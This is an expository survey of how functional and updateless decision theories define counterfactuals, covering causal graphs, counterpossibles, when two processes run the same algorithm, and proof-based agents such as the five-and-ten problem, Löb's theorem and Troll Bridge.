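An agent who reasons about policies needs counterfactuals in which the forecast varies with her choice but the smoking lesion does not. Comparing possible worlds by their similarity doesn't provide them. Yudkowsky and Soares try to get them from a causal diagram by changing which part of it the agent imagines altering.

### Setting a variable

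The computer scientist Judea Pearl represents causal relations as a graph. Each node is a variable, and an arrow from one node to another means that the first directly influences the second. Newcomb's problem needs only a small graph:

- disposition → act
- disposition → prediction → opaque box
- act → payoff ← opaque box

A CDT agent intervenes on her act using Pearl's *do* operator. To apply do(act = one box), she fixes the act and recomputes only what it causally affects, which here is the payoff. All other variables keep their original probabilities.

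Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and the agent is 30 per cent confident that she will take one box. Her probability that the opaque box is full is then 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.01, or 30.4 per cent, and it stays there whichever act she sets. One box is worth $304,000 and both are worth $305,000. In this notation, a CDT agent with observations *x* chooses the act *a* that maximises

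E(V | do(act = *a*), *x*)

where V is the payoff and E its expected value.

### A node for the decision function

In FDT's graph, a node for the agent's decision function replaces the node for her disposition. The function takes her beliefs and goals as input and returns a choice. Arrows run from this node to her act, because her brain computes the function, and to the prediction, because the predictor's model of her computes it too.

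The second arrow stands for subjunctive dependence, which links two working calculators that give the same sum. *Cheating Death in Damascus* says they agree for logical reasons, not causal ones. Yudkowsky and Soares count ordinary causation as a special case of subjunctive dependence. For example, if a calculator had displayed something else, a scribe copying its display would have written something else. Correlation alone doesn't qualify. If a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one in Paris instead would not have changed the color of the one in Tokyo.

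An FDT agent chooses the *a* that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

where *P* is her probabilities and *G* her graph. The expression inside the brackets is the name of a node, the output of the FDT procedure when *P*, *G* and *x* are its inputs. The node therefore belongs to a graph that is one of its own inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares regard this circularity as harmless, because a program can contain an accurate description of itself, and the agent can have a node for her output without knowing its value.

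With the same 99 per cent predictor, the three theories give these results:

| What the agent does | Chance of a full box if she takes one / both | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns her act (EDT) | 99% / 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| Sets her act (CDT) | 30.4% / 30.4% | $304,000 | $305,000 |
| Sets her function's output (FDT) | 99% / 1% | $990,000 | $11,000 |

EDT and FDT agree here. They part over the smoking lesion because FDT's graph has no arrow from the agent's function to the cancer.

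A CDT agent updates on what she observes, whereas an FDT agent uses the observation to pick which node to set. In front of a full transparent box, the FDT agent sets her function's response to a full box, and the resulting graph includes the possibility that she would have found the box empty. Her expected payoffs are the same $990,010 and $11,000 as in the policy calculation. Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version in which the agent sets a whole policy at once, although they say this makes no difference in the cases they discuss.

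The academic who debated the termite letter with Soares, in the exchange MIRI published, suggested that FDT may be a way of writing down problems with good predictors rather than a rival decision theory. On this view, anyone who applied Pearl's methods to the corrected graph would get the right answer. That seems a fair description of the formula, which differs from the CDT formula mainly in the node it sets. Any doubt about FDT's verdicts is therefore a doubt about what setting that node means or where its arrows go.

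### Supposing an impossible output

A mathematical function has the same output for the same input in every possible world. If the agent's function returns "one box" for Newcomb's problem, a conditional beginning "if it had returned 'both boxes'" is a counterpossible, meaning that its "if" part could not be true. Lewis's theory doesn't help with these. No possible world makes the "if" part true, so the theory counts them all as trivially true, including "if my function had returned 'both boxes', the predictor would have given me a third box".

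Yudkowsky and Soares consider avoiding this problem by having the agent ask how she would do with a *different* function in place of her own. But the predictor has modelled the function she actually has. To make the prediction change, she would have to suppose that this model gave the other function's answer, which is impossible for the same reason. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz asks why she can't just suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes. This supposition is consistent, since there could be such agents. But it brings back the problem with backtracking, because an agent of a different kind might also have had a different lesion.

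Schwarz also doubts that anyone knows how to reason from an impossible supposition. Mathematicians do so in proofs by contradiction, as when they suppose that there is a largest prime and derive an absurdity. But in these proofs they accept whatever they can derive, and anything follows from a mathematical falsehood. An agent who reasoned this way could show that the second box would be empty, that it would contain a million, and that it would contain a round square. MacAskill tries to imagine the nearest world where 6288 + 1048 is not 7336, and arrives at one with such different laws of nature that it has no atoms and nothing of value.

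An FDT agent with a graph avoids these results because she doesn't derive everything that follows from her supposition. She changes one node, follows its arrows, and leaves the rest of arithmetic unchanged. This makes her probabilities incoherent, because she stays certain of the axioms of arithmetic, which entail that her function does not return the output she is supposing. Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a theorem of Joyce's that derives the rule of maximising expected utility from simpler conditions on preference and belief. Schwarz objects that the theorem assumes coherent probabilities. It also assumes that an agent who supposes an act supposes that she performs it. But a blackmail victim who supposes that her function outputs "refuse" mostly imagines never receiving a threat, in which case she doesn't refuse anything.

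Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical, not philosophical. They point out that mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if the twin prime conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. The comparison isn't very close, because those mathematicians didn't know whether the conjecture was true, while an FDT agent in Newcomb's problem is nearly certain that her function returns "one box" and still has to evaluate the other output. A better comparison would be asking what else would be different if a *proved* theorem were false, and it is much less clear that people are good at this. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the agent needs to answer only narrow questions about people who predict her, and that humans answer such questions every day.

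### Whether CDT agents suppose impossibilities too

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that CDT is no better off. A CDT agent imagines her act changing while her decision function, and therefore the prediction, stays the same. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048 even though the sum is still 7336.

Schwarz replies that when causal decision theorists ask what would happen if an agent took one box, they imagine her decision function returning "one box" as well. He says that the versions of CDT by Lewis, Joyce and Skyrms do not rely on impossible propositions, and that Pearl's probably does not either.

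The two sides seem to mean different things by "decision function". If the phrase refers to a fixed piece of mathematics, Schwarz's scenario is impossible too. But he can say that her brain would have computed a different function if her neurons had fired a little differently, as they might have. In a deterministic world this may require a small violation of the laws of nature, which raises the same problems as in Betting on the Past, but it doesn't contradict arithmetic, just as a broken calculator that displays 3159 doesn't.

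Abram Demski tried to close this gap in the comments on MacAskill's essay. He argued that physics is mathematics, so a claim about what would have happened physically is a claim about what would have been true mathematically. Another commenter replied that one can take the equations for a physical system, change its state by hand at some moment, and calculate what follows. The change may break a physical law, but the result is well defined. Demski agreed that his argument needed more than the claim that physics is mathematics, and he no longer endorses it in its original form. The objection to CDT is weaker without this argument, though Demski still thinks that any theory for agents who can prove things about their own behaviour will face some form of the problem.

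### Which other facts would change

The graph for Newcomb's problem is easy to draw because, in the story, the predictor has an accurate model of the agent. In other cases the agent has to work out the arrows herself. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but nobody has done the same for subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. Experiments are of limited use because a researcher can't make a fixed function return random outputs and see which other functions' outputs change, the way she could give patients a drug at random and see who recovers.

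Demski suspects that this comparison is too favorable to CDT. He imagines a robot that plays repeatedly against an exact copy of itself, which always does whatever the robot does. The robot might find it easier to conclude that it controls the copy than to discover that the two run on separate computers and have no causal influence on each other. This is plausible, but Demski notes that a robot could reach that conclusion by accident, by treating uncertainty about mathematics as uncertainty about the physical world. That would not give FDT the principled foundation its critics want.

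Bentham's Bulldog develops this point with a predictor whose program is similar to the agent's but not identical, since a real predictor would hardly ever have an exact copy. Suppose the agent's program returns "one box", and so does the predictor's program when it models her. Would the predictor's program have returned "both boxes" if hers had? The programs are two different mathematical functions, so the answer depends on whether one would have a different value in an impossible situation where the other did. Bentham's Bulldog sees no fact that could settle this, and concludes that FDT gives no verdict even in Newcomb's problem unless the simulation is exact.

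An FDT agent might try to treat this as one more uncertainty. Let *k* be her probability that the prediction would follow her output, and suppose that otherwise it would stay as it is. One-boxing is then better by 1,000,000 × *k* − 1,000 dollars, so she takes one box if *k* is above 0.1 per cent. But if Bentham's Bulldog is right, there is nothing for *k* to be the probability of. Demski suggests that such counterfactuals may be partly subjective, as many people think probabilities are. FDT would then give verdicts, but two agents with the same evidence could reach different ones without either making a mistake.

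*k* could be defined by what she would expect about the prediction if she learned that her program was disposed to take both boxes. Bentham's Bulldog objects that this turns FDT into a form of EDT that judges policies. If a predictor looks only for a gene that is common among two-boxers, learning that her program one-boxes would be good evidence that she lacks the gene. She would therefore one-box, although an FDT agent should regard the gene as fixed. She would also stop smoking in the lesion problem.

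She could restrict the rule to what she would learn about other algorithms, which would exclude the lesion. But suppose that an algorithm checks whether she has the lesion and, if so, damages her health and makes her want to smoke. Under the restricted rule, she should now abstain, even though nothing that matters has changed. She seems to need a measure of similarity between programs that is neither their correlation nor an irrelevant resemblance, such as a shared sense of humour. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* defends FDT against Bentham's Bulldog's other arguments but leaves this one to people who know the research.

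Schwarz raises a related question about a single agent, whose function returns an output for every decision problem. If the agent supposes a different output for Newcomb's problem, may she hold fixed the function's outputs for other problems? If not, she might choose an act in Newcomb's problem because of the benefits of a different act in another problem. Drawing a separate node for each problem prevents this, but only by assuming that the outputs are independent, even though one procedure generates them all.

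### Whether two processes run the same algorithm

Even with an exact copy, it isn't obvious what makes it a copy. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the first doesn't. If the minus sign means "negative" in that country, the foreign calculator works out the sum and then negates it, so the two run different algorithms. If it means "positive" there, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill thinks that there are just two physical processes, and that which algorithm each one runs depends on how people interpret it. Whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm, and how many boxes she should take, would then also depend on interpretation.

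He adds that most accounts of computation let a physical process run many algorithms at once, since its physical states can be matched with the steps of a program in many ways. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision algorithm. She would then have to suppose a different economy whenever she supposed a different output, and her choice of boxes could depend on which economy she preferred.

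A commenter answered that the calculators are clearly isomorphic, meaning that relabelling one's outputs gives the other's, and that this is all an FDT agent needs. If the agent's simulation thinks in French, she can compare "one box and *une boîte*" with "two boxes and *deux boîtes*". The labels that matter are those that connect the simulation's output to the money. This answer works well for the calculators but less well for the economy, where relabelling may make it too easy to find a match.

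A reader of Bentham's Bulldog proposed an account by the philosopher David Chalmers as the remedy. Hilary Putnam had argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. One such machine alternates between states A and B. Over seven minutes, a rock's exact physical condition is never the same twice, so we can label its conditions in the odd minutes "A" and those in the even minutes "B". Under these labels, the rock has gone through the sequence ABABABA.

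Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that the rock has matched only one run of the machine. To implement the machine, a system must have a physical state for each of the machine's states, and if it *were* in any of them, it would have to go on reliably to the right next state. This includes transitions that never occur. The rock isn't reliable in this way, because a slight change in its surroundings could have spoiled the sequence. Chalmers finds these conditions too weak, because any object that contains a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings would still implement every automaton that takes no input. He therefore turns to automata whose states have many parts, with rules for how each part depends on the others. Few physical systems have the structure to implement a complicated automaton of this kind.

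By this standard, the economy is unlikely to count as running the agent's algorithm. It would have to match the algorithm both in what it has done and in how it *would* have responded to every decision problem she might face. This "would" expresses an ordinary physical counterfactual, so FDT's defenders can use it without first explaining counterpossibles.

It doesn't follow that each system runs only one algorithm. Shagrir, in *Computation, implementation, cognition*, describes an electronic gate with two inputs that behaves as follows:

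| Inputs | Output |
|---|---|
| Both above 5 volts | 5 to 10 volts |
| Both below 2.5 volts | 0 to 2.5 volts |
| Anything else | 2.5 to 5 volts |

If "1" means more than 5 volts, the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. If "1" means more than 2.5 volts, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes OR. Both readings satisfy Chalmers's conditions, and Shagrir argues that large machines built from such gates could run two equally complicated programs at once.

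A decision problem usually settles which reading matters. If the agent's arm reaches for the second box only when the voltage is above 5, a predictor has to get that threshold right. A harder problem for FDT is that Chalmers's account may be too strict. It requires the inner steps to match, but a predictor could reliably work out what the agent will do by quite different steps. Yudkowsky and Soares require only that the predictor and the agent compute the same function, and they allow the calculators in their example to differ in design. But if matching outputs were enough, a gene that always accompanied two-boxing would seem to qualify, and FDT would lose the distinction between a predictor and a lesion.

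### When the predictor becomes cruder

Most ways of predicting people don't involve running anything like their algorithm. MacAskill suggests that a predictor might rely on someone's past behaviour, or on their nationality if Scots tend to take one box and the English two. It could even paint the transparent box the agent's favourite colour, knowing that she will struggle to leave it behind. An FDT agent regards all these as mere correlations and takes both boxes. MacAskill objects that the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method, and that FDT therefore loses much of its own supposed appeal.

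Several commenters would take both boxes in such cases. If the predictor goes only by nationality, an Englishwoman won't get the million whatever she chooses, so she might as well take the $1,000. Demski agrees that FDT need not favour one box in every problem where EDT does, but thinks a weak link between the agent's decision and the prediction may remain. For example, perhaps a tenth of Scots read the same fairy tale as children, and it still affects how they choose. If a Scottish agent who had read it decided differently, the others who had read it would too, but there are probably too few of them to change what the predictor expects of Scots.

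The same distinction matters in Bomb, where an FDT agent takes Left because the predictor simulated her. If it had instead relied on her nationality and been equally accurate, she would regard the bomb as fixed and pay the $100. Her choice therefore depends on the predictor's method, even when the accuracy and the note are the same, and she might have no way to tell which method it used.

MacAskill also objects that no sharp line separates predictions from mere correlations. Suppose that some physical condition S makes people one-box and also leads to money being in the box, through a process that involves no prediction. An FDT agent takes both boxes. Now suppose that someone sees from S that the agent will one-box and puts the money in for that reason. An FDT agent would presumably now take one box. There are intermediate cases in which this person only half understands what they are doing,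 or in which S itself gradually becomes more like a mind making forecasts. At some point, a tiny physical change would have to switch the right answer under FDT from two boxes to one.

One commenter denied that adding an onlooker changes anything. S comes before the agent's decision and doesn't depend on her function, so she should treat S as fixed and take both boxes in either version. This seems right for the onlooker case, but it doesn't address the sequence in which S turns into a predictor.

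Others replied that good decisions often switch suddenly after a small change. A traveller who prefers the cheaper of two hotels will change her booking if a price change of a penny makes the other one cheaper. Demski adds that CDT has similar jumps, since an agent unsure which of two causal structures is real will change her choice at some exact probability.

Whether these replies work depends on how *k* changes as the predictor becomes cruder. When the traveller switches, the hotels are equally good, so she loses almost nothing by choosing wrongly. An FDT agent is in the same position if *k* falls smoothly, because she switches when *k* reaches 0.1 per cent, where both choices are worth the same. But if a process either computes her function or doesn't, the advantage of one-boxing drops from nearly $1 million to minus $1,000 in a single step. MacAskill objects to a step of that size, and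 there is no such step in the hotel prices.

### Pragmatic FDT

In July 2026, the defender of policy reasoning who compared Bomb to ransomware also proposed a "pragmatic" FDT that uses no theory of counterpossibles. The agent starts from CDT and departs from it only where she can find a usable correspondence between her own decision process and something in the world. She decides in four steps.

1. Work out which act CDT favours and what it is worth. This is the default.
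2. Search for correspondences between her decision process and other processes that are likely to be real.
3. For each one, find the best rule for turning her observations into acts, on the assumption that adopting the rule also sets the matching process. Weight the result by the probability that the correspondence is real. If it isn't, the world behaves as CDT assumes.
4. Adopt the best rule found if it is worth more than the default. Otherwise, do what CDT favours.

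A correspondence between two processes is a relabelling of their inputs and outputs. Suppose that *f* is the agent's process and *g* the other one, that *φ* translates the inputs of *f* into those of *g*, and that *ψ* does the same for outputs. The two correspond if *g*(*φ*(*x*)) = *ψ*(*f*(*x*)) for the inputs that matter. For MacAskill's calculators, *ψ* adds or removes a minus sign, and there is no further question about whether the calculators are "really" the same. Processes can also correspond only in part. For example, two negotiators might correspond only in how they respond to a low offer.

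The search uses ordinary methods. Copies and simulations are the easiest to identify, followed by the same code on another machine, and then different code for the same task, such as two chess programs that always choose the same move. If the agent can't look inside a process, she can feed it many inputs and look for answers that differ from hers. She can also test a predictor with randomised trials, to find out whether its predictions follow people's decisions or only something that usually accompanies them. In the gene case, the trials could vary the amount in the transparent box. Someone who would take both boxes if it held $2,000,000 has the same gene whatever it holds, so a predictor who looks only at the gene will miss changes in that person's decision.

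This proposal excludes the economy because nobody has found a usable correspondence between it and a brain. The switches between one-boxing and two-boxing that MacAskill objected to remain, and there are more of them than he described. Each occurs where a correspondence that the agent can use appears or changes. She takes both boxes against a predictor who relies on nationality, usually takes both against a shrewd judge of character, and takes one against a predictor who actually simulates her. If she becomes clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box there and both in reality.

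The steps leave much to judgement, including how long to search, how closely two processes must match, and how much testing makes a correspondence likely. Agents with different abilities will reach different choices, and the proposal allows this. An agent who can't find a real correspondence falls back on CDT. She can't assume that she would always find one, since there could be a correspondence that holds only if she fails to find it.

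The default also needs a more careful definition. Against a predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time, one-boxing is worth $990,000 if the correspondence is certain. If the agent values the default as a known two-boxer would, she gives the opaque box a 1 per cent chance of being full, and the default is worth $11,000. But if she already expects to take one box, she thinks the box is 99 per cent likely to be full, and the default is worth $991,000. Under the fourth step, she should then take both boxes, but once she expects to do that, one-boxing looks better again. To avoid this cycle, she has to set the default at what a follower of CDT could expect to earn, which already involves supposing that she is a different kind of agent.

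The author concedes one outright failure, against a predictor that rewards the agent for choosing her second-best option. Suppose she can take $100 or $90, and the predictor adds $1,000 to whichever option her procedure ranks second. If she ranks the $100 first, the $90 option is worth $1,090. If she then ranks the $90 option first, the bonus moves to the $100. She always takes the option she ranks first, so she never collects the bonus, while someone who chose on a whim might.

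Yudkowsky and Soares could call that problem unfair, since the bonus depends on how she ranks her options and not only on what she does. They are less sure about a game in which someone punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a particular FDT agent. The punishment depends only on what players do, but that agent is always punished, while agents who follow other theories may not be. They think this game is also unfair to her, and that the right comparison would have a CDT agent play against a copy of himself. But they have no general method for converting one problem into the other.

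## Counterfactuals from proofs and probabilities about one's own program

Before an FDT agent can decide anything, someone has to draw a graph of which predictions depend on her output. Several researchers have tried to do without the graph by giving the agent her own source code and letting her work out what depends on it. She can search for proofs of what follows from each possible output, or calculate the payoff to expect on learning that her program has a certain policy. Both methods replace the counterpossible "if my program had given a different output" with an expression that has an exact mathematical meaning, but that meaning is not always the intended one.

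### Searching for proofs

Suppose the world is a program U, which runs the agent's program A and returns a payoff. In Newcomb's problem, U runs A once to decide whether to fill the opaque box and again to see which boxes the agent takes. The agent knows the code of both programs. For each act *a*, she tries to prove a statement of the form "if A outputs *a*, then U returns *u*". She performs the act with the highest *u*.

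The proofs she needs here are short. If A outputs "one box", the first run fills the box and U returns $1,000,000. If A outputs "both boxes", the first run leaves the box empty and U returns $1,000. She therefore takes one box, without needing to be told which part of U is the predictor.

However, a logical conditional, unlike "if … then" in ordinary speech, is true whenever its "if" part is false. If A in fact outputs "one box", then "if A outputs 'both boxes', U returns $5 billion" is true, and so is the same statement with any other sum. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, remarks that in this sense a different choice would have made Santa appear. When U is a program that a computer could run, such statements are provable as well as true. An agent who proves one of them before finding the intended proof may act on it.

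### The five-and-ten problem

Deriving counterfactuals from proofs about one's own program can go wrong even without a predictor. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a program for this agent that searches for a proof that taking the $5 would pay more. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Surprisingly, if the search runs for long enough, it always finds such a proof, and the program takes the $5.

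The reason is a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. The system can therefore prove that "if" statement only when it can prove P itself. An article in Inference explains that this is surprising because, if the axioms are sound, everything they prove is true, so the "if" statement is true for every P. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is a contradiction, so a system that proves its own consistency also proves a contradiction.

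Now let P be the statement "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. A long enough search finds the proof. P ranks the $5 above the $10, so the agent takes the $5.
3. She gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
4. She doesn't take the $10. The second half of P has a false "if" part, so it is true as well.
5. Therefore, if P is provable, P is true.
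6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the code of the two programs, so the agent's formal system can prove step 5.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P.
8. The agent's search finds that proof, and she takes the $5.

Everything in this argument is true. She can prove that the $10 would be worth nothing because she doesn't take it, and she doesn't take it because she can prove this. Thinking for longer doesn't help her, since the proof is valid. Demski and Garrabrant call this kind of proof spurious.

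They admit to rigging the example by making the $10 a default. A fairer agent would look for any proof about what taking either sum pays, and then take the better one. In *UDT with known search order* (2014), Benson-Tilsen shows that such an agent can still end up with $5 if she knows that she will find a proof that taking the $10 pays nothing, if there is one, before any proof that it pays something else.

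Looking for short proofs first would protect her in the simplest case, because the proof that taking the $10 pays $10 is only a few lines long. But Slepnev's *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* describes a world that runs a long, pointless calculation before it pays out the $10. The proof that taking the $10 pays $10 then has to work through the calculation, while the spurious proof can skip it and stay short. If the long calculation ended in a payoff of $0 instead, a spurious proof might lead her to the right choice by luck.

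### Doing what one can prove one won't do

Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, suggested a fix. Before comparing payoffs, the agent checks whether she can prove that she will not perform some act. If she can, she performs it at once. Researchers call this "playing chicken with the universe".

Slepnev uses the chicken rule to prove that an agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem. The agent can prove from the code of U that taking one box pays $1,000,000. If she could also prove that it pays $42, the two proofs together would show that she doesn't take one box, since it can't pay both amounts. By the chicken rule she would then take one box, and her axioms would have proved something false. So if her axioms are sound, she can't find a spurious proof. The same argument shows that she takes the $10 in the five-and-ten problem.

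Slepnev's agent needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can always tell her whether a statement has a proof. Benson-Tilsen has two other reservations about the rule: it works by undermining the agent's knowledge of herself, and it isn't clear that she would keep it if she could rewrite her own code. But Benson-Tilsen proves that, for one class of simple agents who know their search order, nothing else is guaranteed to work. In that setting, an agent plays chicken by first checking, for each act, whether she can prove that it has an infinite payoff. If she could prove that she won't perform an act, she could also prove that its payoff is infinite, and she would perform it.

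### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which presents results by Sam Eisenstat, describes a case where the repair fails. An agent wants to cross a river. Crossing the bridge safely is worth 10 to her, and wading through the stream is worth 0. A troll under the bridge will blow it up if and only if she crosses for a dumb reason, in which case she loses 10. In the version for agents who search for proofs, the troll blows up the bridge only if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent. Let Q be the statement "if I cross, I lose 10".

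1. Suppose that Q is provable, and that she crosses.
2. She crosses only if she has proved that crossing pays more than the stream, so she has also proved that it pays 10.
3. She has now proved two incompatible payoffs for an act she performs, so arithmetic is inconsistent.
4. The troll blows up the bridge, and she loses 10.
5. Therefore, if Q is provable, Q is true. By Löb's theorem, Q is provable.

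She wades through the stream. Wading is a reasonable choice for an agent who acts only on proofs, because she can't prove that arithmetic is consistent. But her reason is odd. She is certain that the bridge would blow up if she crossed, as though crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent.

The mistake lowers the agent's payoff in the version with probabilities. She crosses if she gives crossing a probability of zero, which is the chicken rule again, and otherwise maximises her expected payoff. The troll blows up the bridge only if she crosses because of that rule. If she thought crossing would lead to an explosion with probability *q*, crossing would be worth 10 × (1 − *q*) − 10 × *q* = 10 − 20*q*, and she should cross whenever *q* is below one-half. Instead, an argument like the one above makes her certain that crossing ends in an explosion, so she would refuse to cross even if the explosion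 lost her only a millionth of a unit.

Demski compares her to the EDT agent who gives up smoking because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, since she treats crossing as a sign that her own logic is broken. A commenter found this reasonable, because if she could cross only after proving her own consistency, then crossing really would mean that she was inconsistent. Demski answers with an example from chess. A player considering an unusual move shouldn't reason that she would have to be mad to make it and that a mad player would then lose. That reasoning might lead her to avoid a good move only because she avoids it.

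The reply offers a convincing rule for weighing moves, but it doesn't supply the missing counterfactual. The agent is vulnerable to spurious proofs without the chicken rule and to the troll with it. Demski adds that counterfactuals based on proof length, another proposed repair, fail in the same way.

### When the agent can work out the forecast

Löb's theorem can also help agents. *Math for AI safety* describes FairBot, a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. One can prove that if "both cooperate" is provable, then both cooperate, so by Löb's theorem "both cooperate" is provable. The two FairBots can have different code, unlike CliqueBots, which cooperate only with exact copies of themselves.

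A predictor can use the same method and fill the opaque box only if it finds a proof that the agent takes one box. How the agent responds depends on which of them can reason about the other. Gary Drescher described a case, known as "agent simulates predictor", in which the predictor is too slow to simulate the agent and relies on a general understanding of her decision theory. The agent is fast enough to simulate the predictor, so she learns its forecast and then treats it as fixed. Taking both boxes now pays $1,000 more than taking one, so she takes both. The predictor can foresee this without simulating her, so it leaves the opaque box empty and she gets $1,000.

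The post *agents that can predict their newcomb predictor* makes this exact using two formal systems, Peano arithmetic and ZFC (the usual axioms of set theory). ZFC is strong enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound.

| Predictor searches | Agent searches | Result |
|---|---|---|
| All proofs in arithmetic | Proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length | One box, $1,000,000 |
| Proofs in ZFC up to a fixed length | All proofs in arithmetic | Both boxes, $1,000 |

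In the first row, the agent can prove that whatever the predictor proves is true. She can therefore show that the predictor forecasts one-boxing if and only if she takes one box, which makes one box worth $1,000,000. In the second row, she has unlimited time but weaker axioms. She can run the predictor's whole search and see the result, but she can't prove that whatever such a search proves in ZFC is true. She proves that taking both boxes pays $1,001,000 if the forecast was one-boxing, or $1,000 if it was two-boxing, in which case she finds nothing better. She takes both boxes either way, and the predictor can prove that she will.

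One commenter thinks two-boxing may be right here, because the agent's axioms don't imply that the predictor is reliable. The commenter was worried, though, that the agent can prove that one-boxing pays $0 but can't prove that it pays $1,000,000.

This is the transparent-box problem again, except that she learns the contents by calculation rather than by looking. Like the EDT agent who would pay for a blindfold, she would gain up to $999,000 from having a slower computer. An updateless agent ignores what she has seen when she evaluates policies, but here she would also have to ignore what she has proved. Demski and Garrabrant list this, as "logical updatelessness", among the open problems of decision theory. In the comments on his post, Slepnev concedes that proof search gives no good account of the case.

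### What to expect on learning one's policy

The other method uses probabilities. The agent asks what payoff she would expect if she learned that her program follows policy *π*. Benson-Tilsen reads Wei Dai's updateless theory in this way. The value of a policy becomes

V(*π*) = Σ P(*w* | my program follows *π*) × U(*w*, *π*)

The earlier policy formula used the plain prior P(*w*). Here the agent treats her policy as evidence about the state of the world. As in EDT, she conditions on what she does, but she conditions on a whole policy and ignores what she has observed, so people call the theory updateless EDT. Unlike a counterpossible, a conditional probability has a definite meaning. Bentham's Bulldog doubts that there is any fact about what a similar program would have output if the agent's program had output something else, but accepts that one twin's cooperation is evidence of the other's.

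| Problem | EDT | Updateless EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | One box |
| Full transparent box | Takes the extra $1,000 | Leaves it |
| Counterfactual mugging | Keeps the $100 | Pays |
| XOR blackmail | Pays $1,000 | Refuses |
| Frustrater | $40 envelope | $40 envelope |
| Bomb | Pays $100 | Takes Left |
| Smoking lesion | Abstains | Abstains |

In XOR blackmail, an agent whose policy is to pay is as likely to have termites as anyone else, so conditioning on the policy leaves the chance of termites at 1 per cent. The theory agrees with the policy formula in the first six rows because the coin, the termites and the predictor's errors are independent of the agent's policy.

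Demski and Garrabrant give a case without an oracle in which the theory has an agent accept a small certain loss. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability *p* that the card is high, and Alice loses *p*² dollars. Bob is rewarded for accuracy and reasons well about Alice. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if that is her policy, Bob will know that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 50 per cent and she loses 25 cents every time. The theory therefore has her hide a low card and accept a certain loss of 25 cents, to reduce what she would have lost with a high card, even though she knows her card is low.

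This calculation only works if Alice could foresee both cards at some earlier time. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a realistic agent sometimes thinks of new possibilities, and its earlier self can't have chosen a policy for those.

### The gene and the lesion

Updateless EDT goes wrong where a policy is evidence about something that doesn't depend on it. Take the predictor from Bentham's Bulldog that looks only for a gene common among two-boxers. Suppose it fills the opaque box for people who lack the gene, and that 90 per cent of one-boxers and 10 per cent of two-boxers lack it. The values are then:

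- one box: 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000
- both boxes: 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000

She takes one box, even though her decision won't change her genes. By the same reasoning, she gives up smoking in the lesion problem, even though smoking is harmless there.

The result gets worse if she takes a genetic test first. Suppose it finds the gene, so she knows that the opaque box is empty. An ordinary EDT agent takes the $1,000. An updateless EDT agent considers how well people do if their policy is to refuse the $1,000 even after such a test. If those people are sufficiently likely to lack the gene, she refuses it too and leaves with nothing. One could defend refusing the extra $1,000 in front of a full transparent box by pointing out that a predictor examined how the agent would respond, but nobody examined that here.

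She can't avoid these results by considering only what her policy implies about other algorithms. That restriction already failed in the version of the lesion problem where an algorithm reads the lesion, and the predictor's test for the gene is also an algorithm.

A better defence would be that the agent has read her own source code. If the gene affects her choice only by affecting her code, then once she knows the code, she learns nothing more about the gene from its output, but she still learns about a predictor that has run the code. This would separate predictors from lesions in the way FDT's supporters want, without a graph. But it requires her to know her code without yet knowing its output, which is impossible for an agent who can work out everything that follows from her code.

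### Acts with probability zero

Once an agent knows what she will do, every other act has a probability of zero. Calculating the expected payoff given an act requires dividing by the act's probability, so the result is 0/0, which is undefined, for any act she is certain not to perform. *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (Hoang, 2020) avoids this by separating the system that forms an agent's beliefs from the system that decides. The first system never assigns certainty to what the second will do, so every act keeps some positive probability.

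Hoang proves that even then no agent can count on choosing well. Suppose there are *n* boxes and a predictor that knows what the agent believes. It puts the prize in the lowest-numbered box that she thinks she has a chance of 1/*n* or less of choosing. There is always such a box, and she can work out which one it is. With ten boxes, she still thinks she is at least 90 per cent likely to choose a different one. Adding the option of a sure payment wouldn't solve the problem, although it does for an EDT agent facing the Frustrater. If she were nearly certain that she would take the payment, she would give every box a probability below one-tenth. The prize would then be in the first box, and she would know it.

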